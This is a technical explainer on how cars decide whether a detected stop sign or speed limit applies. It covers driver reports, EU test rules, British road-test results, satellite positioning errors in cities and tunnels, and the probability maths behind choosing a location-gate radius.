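Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a tester could measure a gate radius. If a Tesla approaching a green light detects a car ahead, it follows that car through the junction. Otherwise, it slows to a stop. The researchers switched the function on at about 40, 60, 90 and 150 m behind a lead car. The Tesla followed from 40 and 60 m but stopped from 90 and 150 m, so they put the threshold at roughly 90 m. On a closed road, a tester could move a stop sign away from a mapped junction in steps and look for a similar change in the car's behaviour. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have shown forged signs to commercial cars, but they were studying attacks, not measuring a radius.

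### What drivers have reported

Drivers have stumbled on some of the missing tests. Most of their reports concern older software, and none establishes what the car's map contained.

CharleyBC, a member of the Tesla Motors Club forum, described a stop sign near home for which the car never gave its usual advance notice of a stop. Several times, the car showed the sign on its screen but still approached the junction at full speed. CharleyBC guessed that the sign wasn't on the map. If that is right, the car behaved as if it ignored detected signs that weren't on the map, a design that is unlikely given Tesla's current manual. Tesla may have changed the software since. The sign may also have been on the map, and the software may have wrongly concluded that it applied to another road.

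In another thread on the forum, *stop control training and mapping*, a driver reported that the car gave advance notice of two of the three stop signs on a regular route. The third sign was hidden, where a rural road met a major highway, and the car stopped for neither the sign nor the junction. After about ten passes in a week, the car suddenly announced that stop too. The driver suspected that new map data had arrived, either with a software update or over a live connection. That is plausible, because a camera would have seen a hidden sign no better on the tenth pass than on the first. If the rural road ended at the highway, the car may have been using the T-junction rule in the manual.

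An experiment from May 2020 is compatible with CharleyBC's experience, although it seems to contradict it. A Tesla owner called Gabriel R. wanted to disprove the claim that Teslas get stop signs only from a map. He put a homemade stop sign in his driveway, and his Model 3 immediately drew it on the screen, according to the Tesla news site Tesmanian. This shows that the camera could detect a sign that no map contained. But Tesmanian doesn't report that the car braked for the sign, or even that it was driving itself at the time. CharleyBC's car also drew a sign on the screen, but then didn't respond to it.

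The screen is a poor guide to what the car will do. Tesla warns that the display in its newer software may not show everything the system takes into account.

Unwanted braking is better evidence, because it shows that the detection got past whatever checks the car had. The Model 3 that braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard is one example. In the forum thread *road problems that could confuse fsd*, a driver in New Jersey described another. A twisted stop sign near the driver's house was visible from the wrong lane, and the Tesla would brake for it on a 45 mph road until the driver overrode the car. The sign was real and probably close to a junction, so a check based on distance alone would have accepted it. A check of which road the sign governs should have rejected it, provided the map held that information. A check of the direction the sign faced would have failed because the sign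 was twisted.

No single design explains all these reports. They come from different versions of the software, which may have used different designs.

### What European rules require for speed limits

Speed assistance is easier to study than braking for stop signs, because every new car in the European Union has to meet the same published rules. A carmaker may use a camera, map data, machine learning or a combination of these. In the preamble to the rules, the European Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. The Commission doesn't require a detailed map, and suggests that the coordinates of built-up areas and main motorways could be enough. Any system that uses satellite positioning must work with Galileo, the EU's satellite system, and with EGNOS, which broadcasts corrections that make satellite positions more accurate.

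The preamble also states that a numerical limit on a real sign should always take precedence over any other information in the car, which is nearly the opposite of a hard gate. But a preamble only explains a law's purpose, and carmakers have to satisfy the requirements and tests that follow it.

The test with unmapped signs uses at least three different speed-limit signs, and the car must have a clear view of each for at least one second. The test is easier than real traffic in two ways. The testers have to avoid showing the car several signs at once, so it never has to choose between the limit for the main road and the one for an exit. They also don't include any signs that the car should ignore, so a system that accepted every sign it saw could pass.

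This test could miss even some false rejections. The car must approach each sign faster than the limit shown, so tests on public roads tend to use signs with lower limits than usual. The Czech cars that ignored a 150 km/h limit because their data only went up to 130 km/h might therefore have passed.

The other important test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The testers and the manufacturer agree the route in advance. The score is the share of the distance over which the car had the correct limit:

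TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

To pass, a car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. The requirement excludes damaged and covered signs.

Because the score is based on distance, a short error lowers it only slightly, even if the error comes at a bad moment. If a car enters a village and takes 200 m to replace the old limit of 90 km/h with the new one of 50 km/h, its score over a 10 km stretch falls by two percentage points, although it was still showing 90 km/h as it passed the first houses.

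When the system can't determine the speed limit in certain difficult conditions, it may display an assumed limit with a question mark beside it. A system that must decide whether to brake for a stop sign has no equivalent option, though it could slow the car a little while it continues to check.

The European Commission requires carmakers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years of a car's life, and to keep the system reliable for at least 14 years. With yearly updates, a new permanent limit could be missing from the map for about a year, during which the car would depend on its camera to detect the sign.

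### Carmakers choose between map and camera

According to Jalopnik, most sign-recognition systems rely on the camera, whereas General Motors' Traffic Sign Recognition takes speed limits from the navigation system. GM's Speed Limit Assist uses both sources, as do Maserati and some Nissan models. A system that uses only navigation data is unaffected by speed-limit stickers on lorries and forged signs, but it can miss temporary limits.

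Valeo's Hana Stolařová pointed out that the carmaker makes this choice, not the supplier. That freedom is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a posted limit should always take precedence, unless carmakers treat the preamble as guidance and design their systems to pass the tests.

Stolařová also told Auto.cz that Valeo's developers concentrate on signs to the right of the road, so that the system doesn't pick up advertisements or signs that vandals have turned round. This is a kind of location check, but it needs neither a map nor the car's position. The approach causes trouble in Germany and some other countries, where the sign marking the end of a town often stands on the left.

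Software could use the map to detect when a car has passed a junction, which in the Czech Republic cancels the posted speed limit, but Auto.cz reports that carmakers don't ask for this function. At least some of the wrong limits that cars show on Czech roads therefore result from carmakers' choices rather than from camera or map failures.

### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research's road test, mentioned earlier, shows how well such combinations work in practice. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the three cars and gives the results for each:

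| Car | Correct by distance | Correct where the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three would meet the European pass mark of 90% by distance. They did worse where the limit changed. Autocar reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow displays don't explain the difference.

The two scores together can be used to estimate roughly how long the errors lasted. The MG showed a wrong limit over 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the changes of limit. If every error began at a change, the average error lasted about a third of the average distance between changes. The same calculation gives about a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. Either the cars corrected most mistakes fairly soon, or they made them mainly where the limit changes often.

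Thatcham traced some of the errors to maps. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data were poorer. LED speed-limit signs were also a problem. Those errors probably came from the camera, since a stored map can't keep up with limits that can change at any time. Neither Auto Express nor Autocar reports what share of the errors came from maps.

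Using both a map and a camera doesn't guarantee a good result. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, describes the hybrid version of the MG ZS as combining map-based limits with live camera images. If the ZS that Thatcham tested worked the same way, the lowest-scoring of the three cars used the combination the Commission recommends. Its low score could be due to a poor camera, a poor map or a poor rule for settling disagreements between them.

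All three cars also displayed limits that don't legally exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan reports that Al-Ani recommended filtering out any reading that isn't a recognised limit in the country. This would be about the coarsest location check possible. The software would only need to know which country the car is in, so a position error of several kilometres would hardly ever matter. None of the three cars seems to have applied such a filter consistently.

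The filter would not catch a wrong limit that is legal elsewhere in the country, such as 60 mph on a 30 mph street. To catch that, the software needs information about the specific road. The BMW made the fewest mistakes, but its wrong limits were much further from the correct ones than the Tesla's, which were usually off by only 10 mph. Comparing the detected limit with the mapped one would catch large errors like the BMW's more easily, because a very large difference is more likely to be a mistake, while a limit 10 mph below the map's could well be a recent change.

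## How far wrong the position can be in streets and tunnels

A location gate around a stop sign needs a far more accurate position than a filter based only on the country. The position error depends heavily on where the car is. On open highways, an ordinary car receiver is usually within about 5 m of the true position. Between tall buildings the error can exceed 100 m, and in a tunnel the receiver has no signal.

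### From distances to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a signal that carries its time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Its own clock is cheap, though, and a clock error of one microsecond changes every measured distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown:

ρᵢ = dᵢ + c × δ + εᵢ

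Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i (the *pseudorange*), dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and δ is the receiver's clock error. The last term, εᵢ, is the error from all other sources, such as the atmosphere and reflections. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. With more than four, it usually uses least squares, which finds the position that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the measured and predicted pseudoranges.

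Russia's GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou add satellites to those of GPS, but each system keeps its own time. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Seamless Accurate Positioning in Deep Urban Area based on Mode Switching*, explain that each extra system normally adds an unknown clock difference, so a receiver combining three systems needs six satellites. In their test in Seoul, GPS and BeiDou time differed by about 100 nanoseconds, equivalent to 30 m of distance.

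The directions of the satellites matter as much as their number. Suppose a car is in the middle of a street 30 m wide, and the roofs on both sides are 60 m above its antenna. The antenna has a clear view almost down to the horizon along the street, but across the street it can see only satellites more than 76 degrees above the horizon.

If two satellites are at the same elevation on opposite sides of the street, moving the car 1 m towards one of them changes the difference between its distances to the two satellites by 2 × cos(elevation) metres. That is 1.73 m for satellites at 30 degrees, but only 0.48 m at 76 degrees. If measurement errors make the difference wrong by 10 m, the car's calculated position is 5.8 m too far to one side with the low pair and 21 m with the high pair.

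Tall buildings magnify position errors mostly in the direction across the street. Lee and colleagues describe these errors as an ellipse stretched in that direction. When a receiver has few satellites to spare, one bad measurement also has more influence because there are fewer good ones to outweigh it.

### How reflections lengthen the distance

Buildings also corrupt the measurements themselves. In the same street, suppose a satellite is 60 degrees above the horizon to the north, directly across the street. The northern building blocks the direct signal. But the signal also passes over that building, hits the southern wall 26 m above the antenna and bounces down to the car. This is non-line-of-sight reception, and the extra distance follows from a mirror image:

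1. The southern wall is 15 m from the car, so the car's mirror image lies 15 m behind the wall, 30 m from the real car.
2. The path from the satellite to the car by way of the wall is exactly as long as a straight path to the mirror image.
3. The satellite is so far away that the paths to the car and to its image are practically parallel. The second is longer by 30 m × cos(60°), or 15 m.

In general, the extra distance a reflected signal travels is twice the distance to the wall times the cosine of the satellite's elevation. Wen and Hsu (2021), in *3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation in Urban Canyons*, use an equivalent formula to correct measurements from reflected signals. In their Hong Kong recordings, the signal from one satellite at an elevation of 56 degrees travelled an extra 48.5 m. By the formula, the reflecting wall was about 44 m away.

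In multipath, the receiver gets both the direct signal and the reflection, and the two overlap. Lee and colleagues put the largest possible error from this at about 150 m. The error from non-line-of-sight reception has no such limit and can in principle reach kilometres.

Reflections and blockages also change from moment to moment. Wen and Hsu note that double-decker buses, like buildings, reflect signals. In one of their recordings, an overhead traffic-signal pole blocked the signals from three satellites. The position can therefore become less accurate at a junction, where a location gate depends most on it.

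### Measured errors on highways and in cities

The most extensive measurements of an ordinary car receiver come from Ford. Reid, Pervez and colleagues (2019), in *Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways*, collected data over 27,500 km of driving in the United States and Canada. Their two cars carried production-grade receivers, which used GPS, GLONASS and Galileo on a single frequency, and a survey-grade reference system. The horizontal error was no more than 3.07 m in 68% of the measurements, 5.30 m in 95% and 9.38 m in 99%.

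These figures make the positioning look somewhat more accurate than it is. The team compared the two systems only at the roughly 55% of positions where the reference system estimated its own error at under 10 cm, probably those with a good view of the sky. They also subtracted constant offsets before the comparison, assuming that a carmaker could calibrate these out. Even at the selected positions, the error rose sharply in the centres of large cities.

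Wen and Hsu drove through two Hong Kong streets with a low-cost u-blox M8T receiver. Its mean horizontal error was 31.02 m in the first street and 30.68 m in the second, where the buildings are taller. The largest errors were 177.59 m and 92.32 m.

Lee and colleagues drove for half an hour in Seoul, mostly along Teheran-ro, a street with some of the world's worst satellite reception. On average, only 3.74 GPS satellites were available, fewer than the four a receiver needs. Adding GLONASS and BeiDou satellites raised the average to 10.8. Even so, a NovAtel FlexPak6, a professional receiver using corrections from a reference station, computed a position for only 64.8% of the drive. Lee and colleagues also write that a conventional receiver would have had no position for 96.6% of the drive, which contradicts this result. When the FlexPak6 had a position, its root-mean-square horizontal error,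 which gives large errors more weight than a mean does, was 11.1 m.

The largest figures come from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model*. They recorded data at three fixed sites in Hong Kong with a u-blox F9P receiver and calculated each position by ordinary least squares. The three-dimensional RMS error was 34.8 m on a waterfront, 74.7 m beside a high-rise building and 131.9 m at a site surrounded by high-rises. These figures include height error, which doesn't affect a location gate.

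| Test | Receiver | Type of error | Typical error | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways, Reid and colleagues | Production car receiver | Horizontal | 3.07 m or less in 68% of cases | Above 9.38 m in 1% of cases |
| Hong Kong, first street, Wen and Hsu | u-blox M8T | Horizontal | Mean 31.02 m | Maximum 177.59 m |
| Hong Kong, second street, Wen and Hsu | u-blox M8T | Horizontal | Mean 30.68 m | Maximum 92.32 m |
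| Seoul, Lee and colleagues | NovAtel FlexPak6 | Horizontal | RMS 11.1 m | Maximum 101.0 m |
| Hong Kong, fixed sites, Li and colleagues | u-blox F9P | Three-dimensional | RMS 34.8 to 131.9 m | Above 400 m at the worst site |

Wen and Hsu give the mean and spread of the Hong Kong errors, which convert to an RMS error of about 49 m in the first street and 41 m in the second. The RMS error in Seoul was roughly a quarter as large, but the receiver there gave no position for more than a third of the drive, while the Hong Kong receiver always gave one. For a location gate, having no position is arguably safer than having one that is 100 m out, because the software can detect a missing position and use another rule.

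### Across the road and along it

Map matching removes part of these errors. Suppose a road runs from west to east, and the estimated position is 12 m too far north and 9 m too far east, a total error of 15 m. Map matching moves the estimate onto the road, which corrects the northward error. It can't correct the eastward error, because a point 9 m further along the road is also on the road.

This works well in a street between tall buildings, where most of the error usually lies across the street. But even perfect map matching does not correct the error along the road, the one that matters for a stop sign or a junction, since each is a point on the road. On Ford's highways, the error along the road was up to 4.44 m in 95% of cases and 7.95 m in 99%, slightly more than the error across it.

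A large enough error across the road can also make the software choose the wrong road, as happened to Bargeton and colleagues at an exit. A mean error of 30 m, as in Hong Kong, is easily enough to put the car's estimated position on a service road or a parallel street. The software can't use the direction of travel to tell the two roads apart if both run the same way.

Bends and turns help the software correct the car's position along the road. When a car turns right at a junction, the software can use the change in heading to place the car just past that junction. A long straight road has no such changes in heading, so an error along the road can persist until the next bend or the next good satellite position.

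### Tunnels

In a tunnel, the car has to rely on dead reckoning. The software starts from the last satellite position and adds up the car's movements, using distance measured at the wheels and direction from a gyroscope. Every small error carries into all later positions, as does any error in the starting position. A car that enters a tunnel from a street canyon may already be 10 m or more off.

In a straight tunnel, a direction error moves the estimated position mainly sideways, while a distance error moves it along the road. If the heading is wrong by a constant 1 degree, the estimated position after 1 km is 1,000 m × sin(1°), or about 17 m, too far to one side, but only 15 cm off along the road. If a worn tyre is 1% smaller than the software assumes, the wheel turns more often per kilometre, and the estimated position after the same distance is 10 m too far forward. Map matching can correct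 the 17 m error, provided there is no parallel tunnel, but not the 10 m error.

*Wheel-GINS* (2025) provides a measured drift rate for a car with a low-cost inertial chip. The gyroscope in this chip has a bias of 200 degrees per hour. Left uncorrected, that would turn the estimated heading by 1 degree every 18 seconds, so the software estimates the bias and subtracts it. The researchers switched off the satellite positions in their recordings for up to two minutes at a time, while the car averaged about 6 m/s. With wheel speed included, the largest horizontal errors were:

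| Time without satellites | Approximate distance | Largest error | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 180 m | 0.71 m | 0.4% |
| 60 s | 360 m | 1.91 m | 0.5% |
| 120 s | 720 m | 4.46 m | 0.6% |

An error of 0.6% of the distance would be about 6 m after a 1 km tunnel. That percentage grows as the outage gets longer, so 7 m may be closer at that speed. But a car at 80 km/h would spend only 45 seconds in the tunnel, which leaves less time for the heading to drift.

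A production car would probably do worse, because the researchers calibrated the wheel speed beforehand and started each simulated outage from a position accurate to centimetres. The calibration becomes less accurate as tyre pressure, load and the road surface change the effective size of the wheels.

Measuring wheel speed greatly reduces the position error. In *OdoNet* (2021), which also simulated outages, the largest errors after 60 seconds were typically 3.14 m with a wheel sensor and 12.31 m without one. A neural network that estimated the car's speed from the inertial sensor alone reduced the 12.31 m error to 3.95 m.

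*Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Xiaomi YU7 in a long spiral tunnel in Hebei, China. In the longest stretch without satellite signals, dead reckoning strayed up to 386 m from the planned route, and the heading was off by 2.1 degrees on average.

Their remedy is a more elaborate form of map matching. The software finds the rotation and shift that best fit the most recent part of the dead-reckoned track to the same stretch of the planned route. If the directions agree and the fit is good, it feeds the shifted position back as if it were a rather imprecise satellite position. This also helps correct the heading, whereas moving the car to the nearest point on the road would not.

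The method reduced the largest deviation from 386 m to 22.7 m and the mean deviation from 143 m to 0.7 m. In a curved section, the largest deviation fell only from 32.6 m to 27.5 m. These figures are distances from the route, not from the car's true position, so an estimate that is on the route but 20 m too far along it could have a deviation near zero. Cui and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable on long straight roads, where every stretch has the same shape, and in parallel tunnels.

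After a car leaves a tunnel, its receiver takes time to find the satellites again. In Ford's data, the reference system regained ordinary satellite positioning within 7 seconds in 95% of cases, though this is only a rough guide because most of the interruptions were probably shorter than those in a long tunnel. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 m in that time, so it could reach a stop sign just beyond the exit while still relying on dead reckoning.

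When the satellite signal returns, the estimated position may jump by the whole accumulated error. The jump could place the car past a mapped stop sign that it has not yet reached. Cui and colleagues' software takes steps to avoid such jumps.

### Better methods and what they need

The easiest improvement is a better assumption about errors. Ordinary least squares suits errors that follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found that a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but thicker tails, fits urban measurements better. At their waterfront site, distance errors would exceed 80 m about once in 66,000 measurements under the fitted normal distribution, but once in 2,200 under the fitted logistic distribution. A designer who used the normal distribution to set a gate radius would therefore underestimate how often the gate fails.

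The logistic curve also leads to a different way of calculating the position. Each measurement gets a weight of

w(r) = tanh(r/2) / r

where r is the mismatch between the measured distance and the one the estimated position implies, divided by a typical error. A measurement with r = 10 gets only a fifth of the weight of one that fits perfectly, whereas least squares gives both the same weight. The new method reduced the three-dimensional error from 34.8 to 31.0 m on the waterfront, from 74.7 to 51.8 m beside the high-rise and from 131.9 to 112.9 m at the worst site. It needs no new sensors and takes a fraction of a millisecond per position. But the remaining errors are still much too large for a gate around a single sign.

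Wen and Hsu used a lidar, a laser scanner on the car, to build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings and work out which satellites the buildings were hiding. Discarding the reflected signals from those satellites raised the mean error in the first street from 9.57 to 11.63 m, because too few satellites remained and they were badly spread. The mean error fell to 7.92 m when they instead kept the reflected signals, corrected the distances where the lidar had found the reflecting wall, and gave the other reflected signals less weight.

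Most of the improvement in that street, however, came from recalculating the receiver's positions from the same signals, with more weight for strong signals and high satellites, rather than from the lidar. Recalculation alone reduced the mean error from 31.02 to 9.57 m. In the second street, it reduced the error from 30.68 to 23.79 m, and the lidar reduced it further to 17.09 m. (One passage in the paper gives 13.32 m, but the results and the conclusion both give about 17 m.) The lidar often couldn't capture the tops of the taller buildings there, so it missed most of the hidden satellites high in the sky.

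Lee and colleagues did much better without a lidar. A receiver can also track the phase of the radio wave, which reflections disturb by only a few centimetres. If the measured distance suddenly grows by 20 m and the phase doesn't change to match, a reflection must have caused the jump. Their software calculates the error in each satellite's measured distance while the position is still reliable, then uses the phase to update those values. On the Seoul drive, it gave a position throughout, with an RMS horizontal error of 1.2 m and a maximum of 2.7 m.

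This method needs a two-frequency receiver and a good starting position, which a car that has just left an underground car park in the city centre doesn't have. The uncertainty also grows until the car next has a clear view of the sky, which took more than nine minutes at one point in Seoul. The result comes from a single half-hour drive, so the test would be worth repeating elsewhere.

The most accurate satellite method, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), uses the phase of the GPS wave to measure the distance to the satellite. The wave repeats every 19 cm, and a receiver can determine its position within one cycle very precisely. Corrections from a nearby reference station then allow it to work out how many whole cycles lie between it and the satellite. The solution is called a *fix*.

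*Deep urban unaided precise Global Navigation Satellite System vehicle positioning* (Humphreys, Murrian and Narula, 2019) reports a two-hour test of real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning in and around the centre of Austin, Texas. The receiver had a fix 87.2% of the time, and 95% of the fixed positions were within 14 cm horizontally. The fix was wrong 2.4% of the time. Wrong fixes are a problem for a system that uses position to decide whether a sign applies, because the software assigns them high confidence and can keep using one for several seconds.

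The Austin team used their own receiver software and a reference station within 4 km of the whole route. With a station up to 15 km away, the share of wrong fixes rose to 7.7%. Other receivers have done much worse in cities. Humphreys and colleagues cite a test in which no low- or mid-priced model had a fix more than 35% of the time in urban areas, apparently because the receivers recovered slowly after bridges. In Seoul, Lee and colleagues' professional receiver never achieved a fix, and its RMS error in RTK mode was 14.3 m, larger than with simpler corrections.

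Lidar can help here too. In *3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation for Reliable GNSS-RTK Positioning*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2022) used objects found by lidar as "virtual satellites". A building front beside the car provides a measurement from low down and across the street, where real satellites are missing. In Hong Kong, this raised the share of positions with a fix from about 14% to about 30%. Most positions still had no fix, although the error was usually under a metre.

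A car can also locate itself by comparing what its sensors detect with a map of landmarks. Reid and colleagues note that this complements satellite positioning, because cities have many landmarks and few visible satellites, while open highways have the reverse. Possatti and colleagues' car located itself with a laser scanner. A camera is cheaper but works poorly in fog, heavy rain and snow. Lane markings mainly correct the position across the road, which map matching already does, whereas poles, stop lines and signs can correct it along the road.

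Signs are risky landmarks for a car that uses its position to decide whether a detected sign applies. If the software assumes that a detected stop sign is the mapped one and shifts the car's position to match, the sign will appear to be in the right place even if it is only a picture on a billboard. The software should therefore estimate the car's position from landmarks other than the sign it is checking.

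## How wide the gate has to be

A wider gate causes fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. Basic probability theory gives the smallest radius that keeps false rejections to a given rate. The examples use illustrative values, since no carmaker appears to have published its own.

### The radius for a given rate of false rejections

Suppose the camera and the map are perfect, and the only error is in the car's estimated position. That error has a north–south part and an east–west part. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The probability that the total error lies between r and r + dr is then

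(r / s²) × exp(−r² / 2s²) dr

The detected sign inherits the car's position error, so the gate rejects a real sign whenever that error exceeds the gate radius R. Adding up the probabilities of all errors above R gives

P(false rejection) = exp(−R² / 2s²)

and solving for R gives

R = s × √(2 ln(1/P))

R must be about 3.7 times s to keep false rejections to one in 1,000. If s is 3 m, somewhat worse than an ordinary car receiver achieves on an open highway, the gate needs a radius of about 11 m. If s is 15 m, which is between the errors measured in Seoul and Hong Kong, it needs a radius of about 56 m.

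A stricter target doesn't need a much larger radius. Limiting false rejections to one in a million requires a radius of 5.3s, which is 41% larger than the radius for one in 1,000. But this holds only if very large errors are as rare as the normal distribution predicts.

### How much of the road the gate covers

Increasing the gate's radius from 11 to 56 m increases the area around each mapped sign from about 390 to 9,800 m², a factor of 25. On a road with a mapped stop sign every 100 m, the 11 m gates accept detections on 22% of the road. The 56 m gates overlap and cover all of it, so a billboard with a picture of a stop sign would pass the check anywhere on that road.

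If the stop signs are 1 km apart, the same 56 m gate covers only 11% of the road and still rejects most misplaced detections. Wide gates therefore do the most harm in cities, where junctions are close together and position errors are largest.

The software must also compare a detected sign only with mapped signs of the same type. In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) used a 1.2 km stretch of urban road with 33 signs, or one every 36 m on average. If those signs were evenly spaced and the gate ignored their type, every point on the road would be within an 18 m gate radius of a sign.

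In their simulation of 50 cars mapping these signs, when the best method first grouped detections by sign type, it scored 90.6% on a measure that accounts for both missing and spurious signs. Without that step, it scored 71.2% because it merged different signs that stood close together.

### Deciding at stopping distance

At 50 km/h, a gate centred on the car needed a radius of about 50 m. At 50 mph (22.4 m/s), the stopping distance alone is about 83 m (v²/2a, braking at 3 m/s²). To open late in only one approach in 1,000, the gate needs an extra 3.1 × s, where s is now the error along the road. That brings the radius to about 93 m for s = 3 m and 130 m for s = 15 m, and each second of processing time adds 22 m. With stop signs 100 m apart, even the 93 m gate is open almost everywhere.

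A gate centred on the mapped sign doesn't need such a large radius, but the system still has to decide whether the sign applies by the time the car is 83 m away. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues write that front cameras can recognize signs up to 100 m away. At 50 mph, a car that recognized the sign at 100 m would have about three-quarters of a second before it had to brake.

### Adding map and camera errors

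Errors in the map and in the camera's measurements also move the detected sign away from its mapped position. Reid and colleagues note that map and satellite errors "stack up". If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as

s_total = √(s_position² + s_map² + s_camera²)

The camera's error depends on its distance from the sign. *Object Recognition from very few Training Examples for Enhancing Bicycle Maps* (2017) reports an error of 6.76 m for signs located from a bicycle with a camera and GPS, and the error grew with distance. Suppose the camera's error is 10% of the distance, or 8.3 m at 83 m, and the map's error is 2 m. For simplicity, assume each error is equally large in both directions, although a camera's distance error is along its line of sight.

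| Standard deviation | Open road | Street canyon |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 m | 15 m |
| Map | 2 m | 2 m |
| Camera, sign 83 m away | 8.3 m | 8.3 m |
| Combined | 9.1 m | 17.3 m |
| Radius for one false rejection in 1,000 | 34 m | 64 m |

On the open road, the camera is now the main source of error, and the required radius triples from 11 to 34 m. In the street canyon, between tall buildings, the radius grows only from 56 to 64 m. A better camera would therefore allow a much narrower gate on the open road but only a slightly narrower one in the street canyon.

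Averaging the sign's position over several images reduces the camera's random errors but not its constant ones, such as those from a slight misalignment. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues separate the two kinds of error in their simulation.

A more cautious method adds the largest expected errors. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) allows for 10 m of error in the map and 10 m in the detected position, so it treats two signs of the same type as one if they are less than 20 m apart. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors would give about 14 m. The software uses the 20 m threshold to find map changes, so a wrong match produces a bad map entry but doesn't directly make a car miss a stop sign.

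### Why real errors need more room

In practice, large position errors are more common than the Gaussian formula predicts. In Reid and colleagues' highway data, 68% of errors were within 3.07 m, which corresponds to s = 2.03 m. For one false rejection in 1,000, the formula then gives a gate radius of 7.6 m. But 5% of the errors exceeded 5.30 m and 1% exceeded 9.38 m, so this gate would reject between 1% and 5% of real signs, at least ten times the target rate.

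One period of bad reception can also cover a car's whole approach to a sign, so the system may reject the sign in every one of the dozens of images the camera takes of it. If the position error changed at random from one image to the next, a sign rejected once would probably pass a moment later. A car at 50 mph covers the last 83 m in under four seconds. When the reference receiver in Reid and colleagues' cars dropped below six satellites, the interruption lasted 1.5 seconds or less in half the cases but more than 26 seconds in 5% of them.

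Averaging over time may not help, because it reduces the scatter in position errors but not their average. In Li and colleagues' data from the Hong Kong waterfront, the three-dimensional error had an RMS value of 34.8 m but a standard deviation of only 11.1 m, so the average error was about 33 m. Their improved method cut the standard deviation to 4.5 m, but the average error was still about 31 m.

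False rejections will probably also cluster at certain junctions, because the buildings that reflect the signals don't move. A car that misses one stop sign in 1,000 overall could miss the one near its owner's home far more often.

### One radius for every road

Street canyons and tunnels push designers towards wide gates if the car uses one fixed radius that has to work in the worst places. An 11 m gate suits the open road in the example, but with s = 15 m it would reject 76% of real signs. The designer would have to choose 56 m and use it everywhere.

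Choosing the radius from the average rate of false rejections could make it too small for street canyons. Suppose 1% of stop signs are in street canyons, where s = 15 m, and the rest are on roads where s = 3 m. If we ignore map and camera errors, a radius of 32 m wrongly rejects one stop sign in 1,000 overall, but nearly all of these are in the canyons, where it rejects one in ten. That canyon rate seems unacceptable for a function that brakes at junctions.

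Tunnels are a weaker reason for a wide gate. Stop signs inside them are rare, so the risk is mainly at signs just beyond the exit. After a short tunnel, the position error may be small enough for a moderate radius to cover. After a long, winding one like the tunnel in Hebei, no useful gate could be wide enough, and it would be better to suspend the position check until satellite signals return.

### A radius that follows the estimated error

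The software can instead adjust the radius to the current uncertainty. Most positioning software estimates its own standard deviation, so the gate can use 3.7 times that value. It can also treat the two directions separately, and accept a detection if

(a / s_a)² + (b / s_b)² ≤ 13.8

where a and b are the distances between the detected and mapped signs along and across the road, and s_a and s_b are the corresponding standard deviations. If the two are equal, this is again a circle with a radius of 3.7s. *Towards 6G Single-Anchor Vehicle Localization Exploiting Radio-Reflective Road Markings in Tunnel Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of gate to match radio measurements to the objects it is tracking.

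Everything now depends on whether the receiver's estimate of its own error is right. If the true standard deviation is s but the receiver reports ŝ, a gate designed for one false rejection in 1,000 has an actual rate of

P(false rejection) = 0.001^((ŝ/s)²)

If the receiver reports half the true error, the false rejection rate rises from 0.1% to 18%. If it reports twice the true error, false rejections practically disappear, but the gate covers four times the necessary area. For a stop sign, overestimating the error is the safer mistake. Li and colleagues similarly found that, in their positioning method, setting the expected error far too low did more harm than setting it too high.

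The table compares these rules for a road with stop signs every 100 m, again ignoring map and camera errors.

| Gate | False rejections, s = 3 m | False rejections, s = 15 m | Road covered, s = 3 m | Road covered, s = 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 11 m | 0.1% | 76% | 22% | 22% |
| Fixed, 32 m | Practically none | 10% | 64% | 64% |
| Fixed, 56 m | Practically none | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, correct estimate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22% | 100% |
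| Adaptive, estimate half the true value in the canyon | 0.1% | 18% | 22% | 56% |

With a correct estimate, the adaptive gate performs as well as the best fixed gate in both places. It still excludes nothing in the street canyon, because no radius can make up for missing information about the car's position.

Storing the expected position error in the map can help guard against a receiver that underestimates its own error. Reid and colleagues propose a map layer that records how well satellite positioning works on each stretch of road, based on data from passing cars or on simulations with three-dimensional models of the surroundings. The gate could then use the larger of the receiver's estimate and the stored value.

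### Protection levels

A standard deviation describes typical errors, not the rare ones that make a gate fail. Aviation uses a *protection level*, an upper limit on the position error, which the receiver keeps recalculating. It comes with a stated risk that the real error exceeds the limit without a timely warning. CW Journal's *GNSS Integrity for Autonomous Driving* gives an example risk of 1 in 100 million per operation, such as a landing approach.

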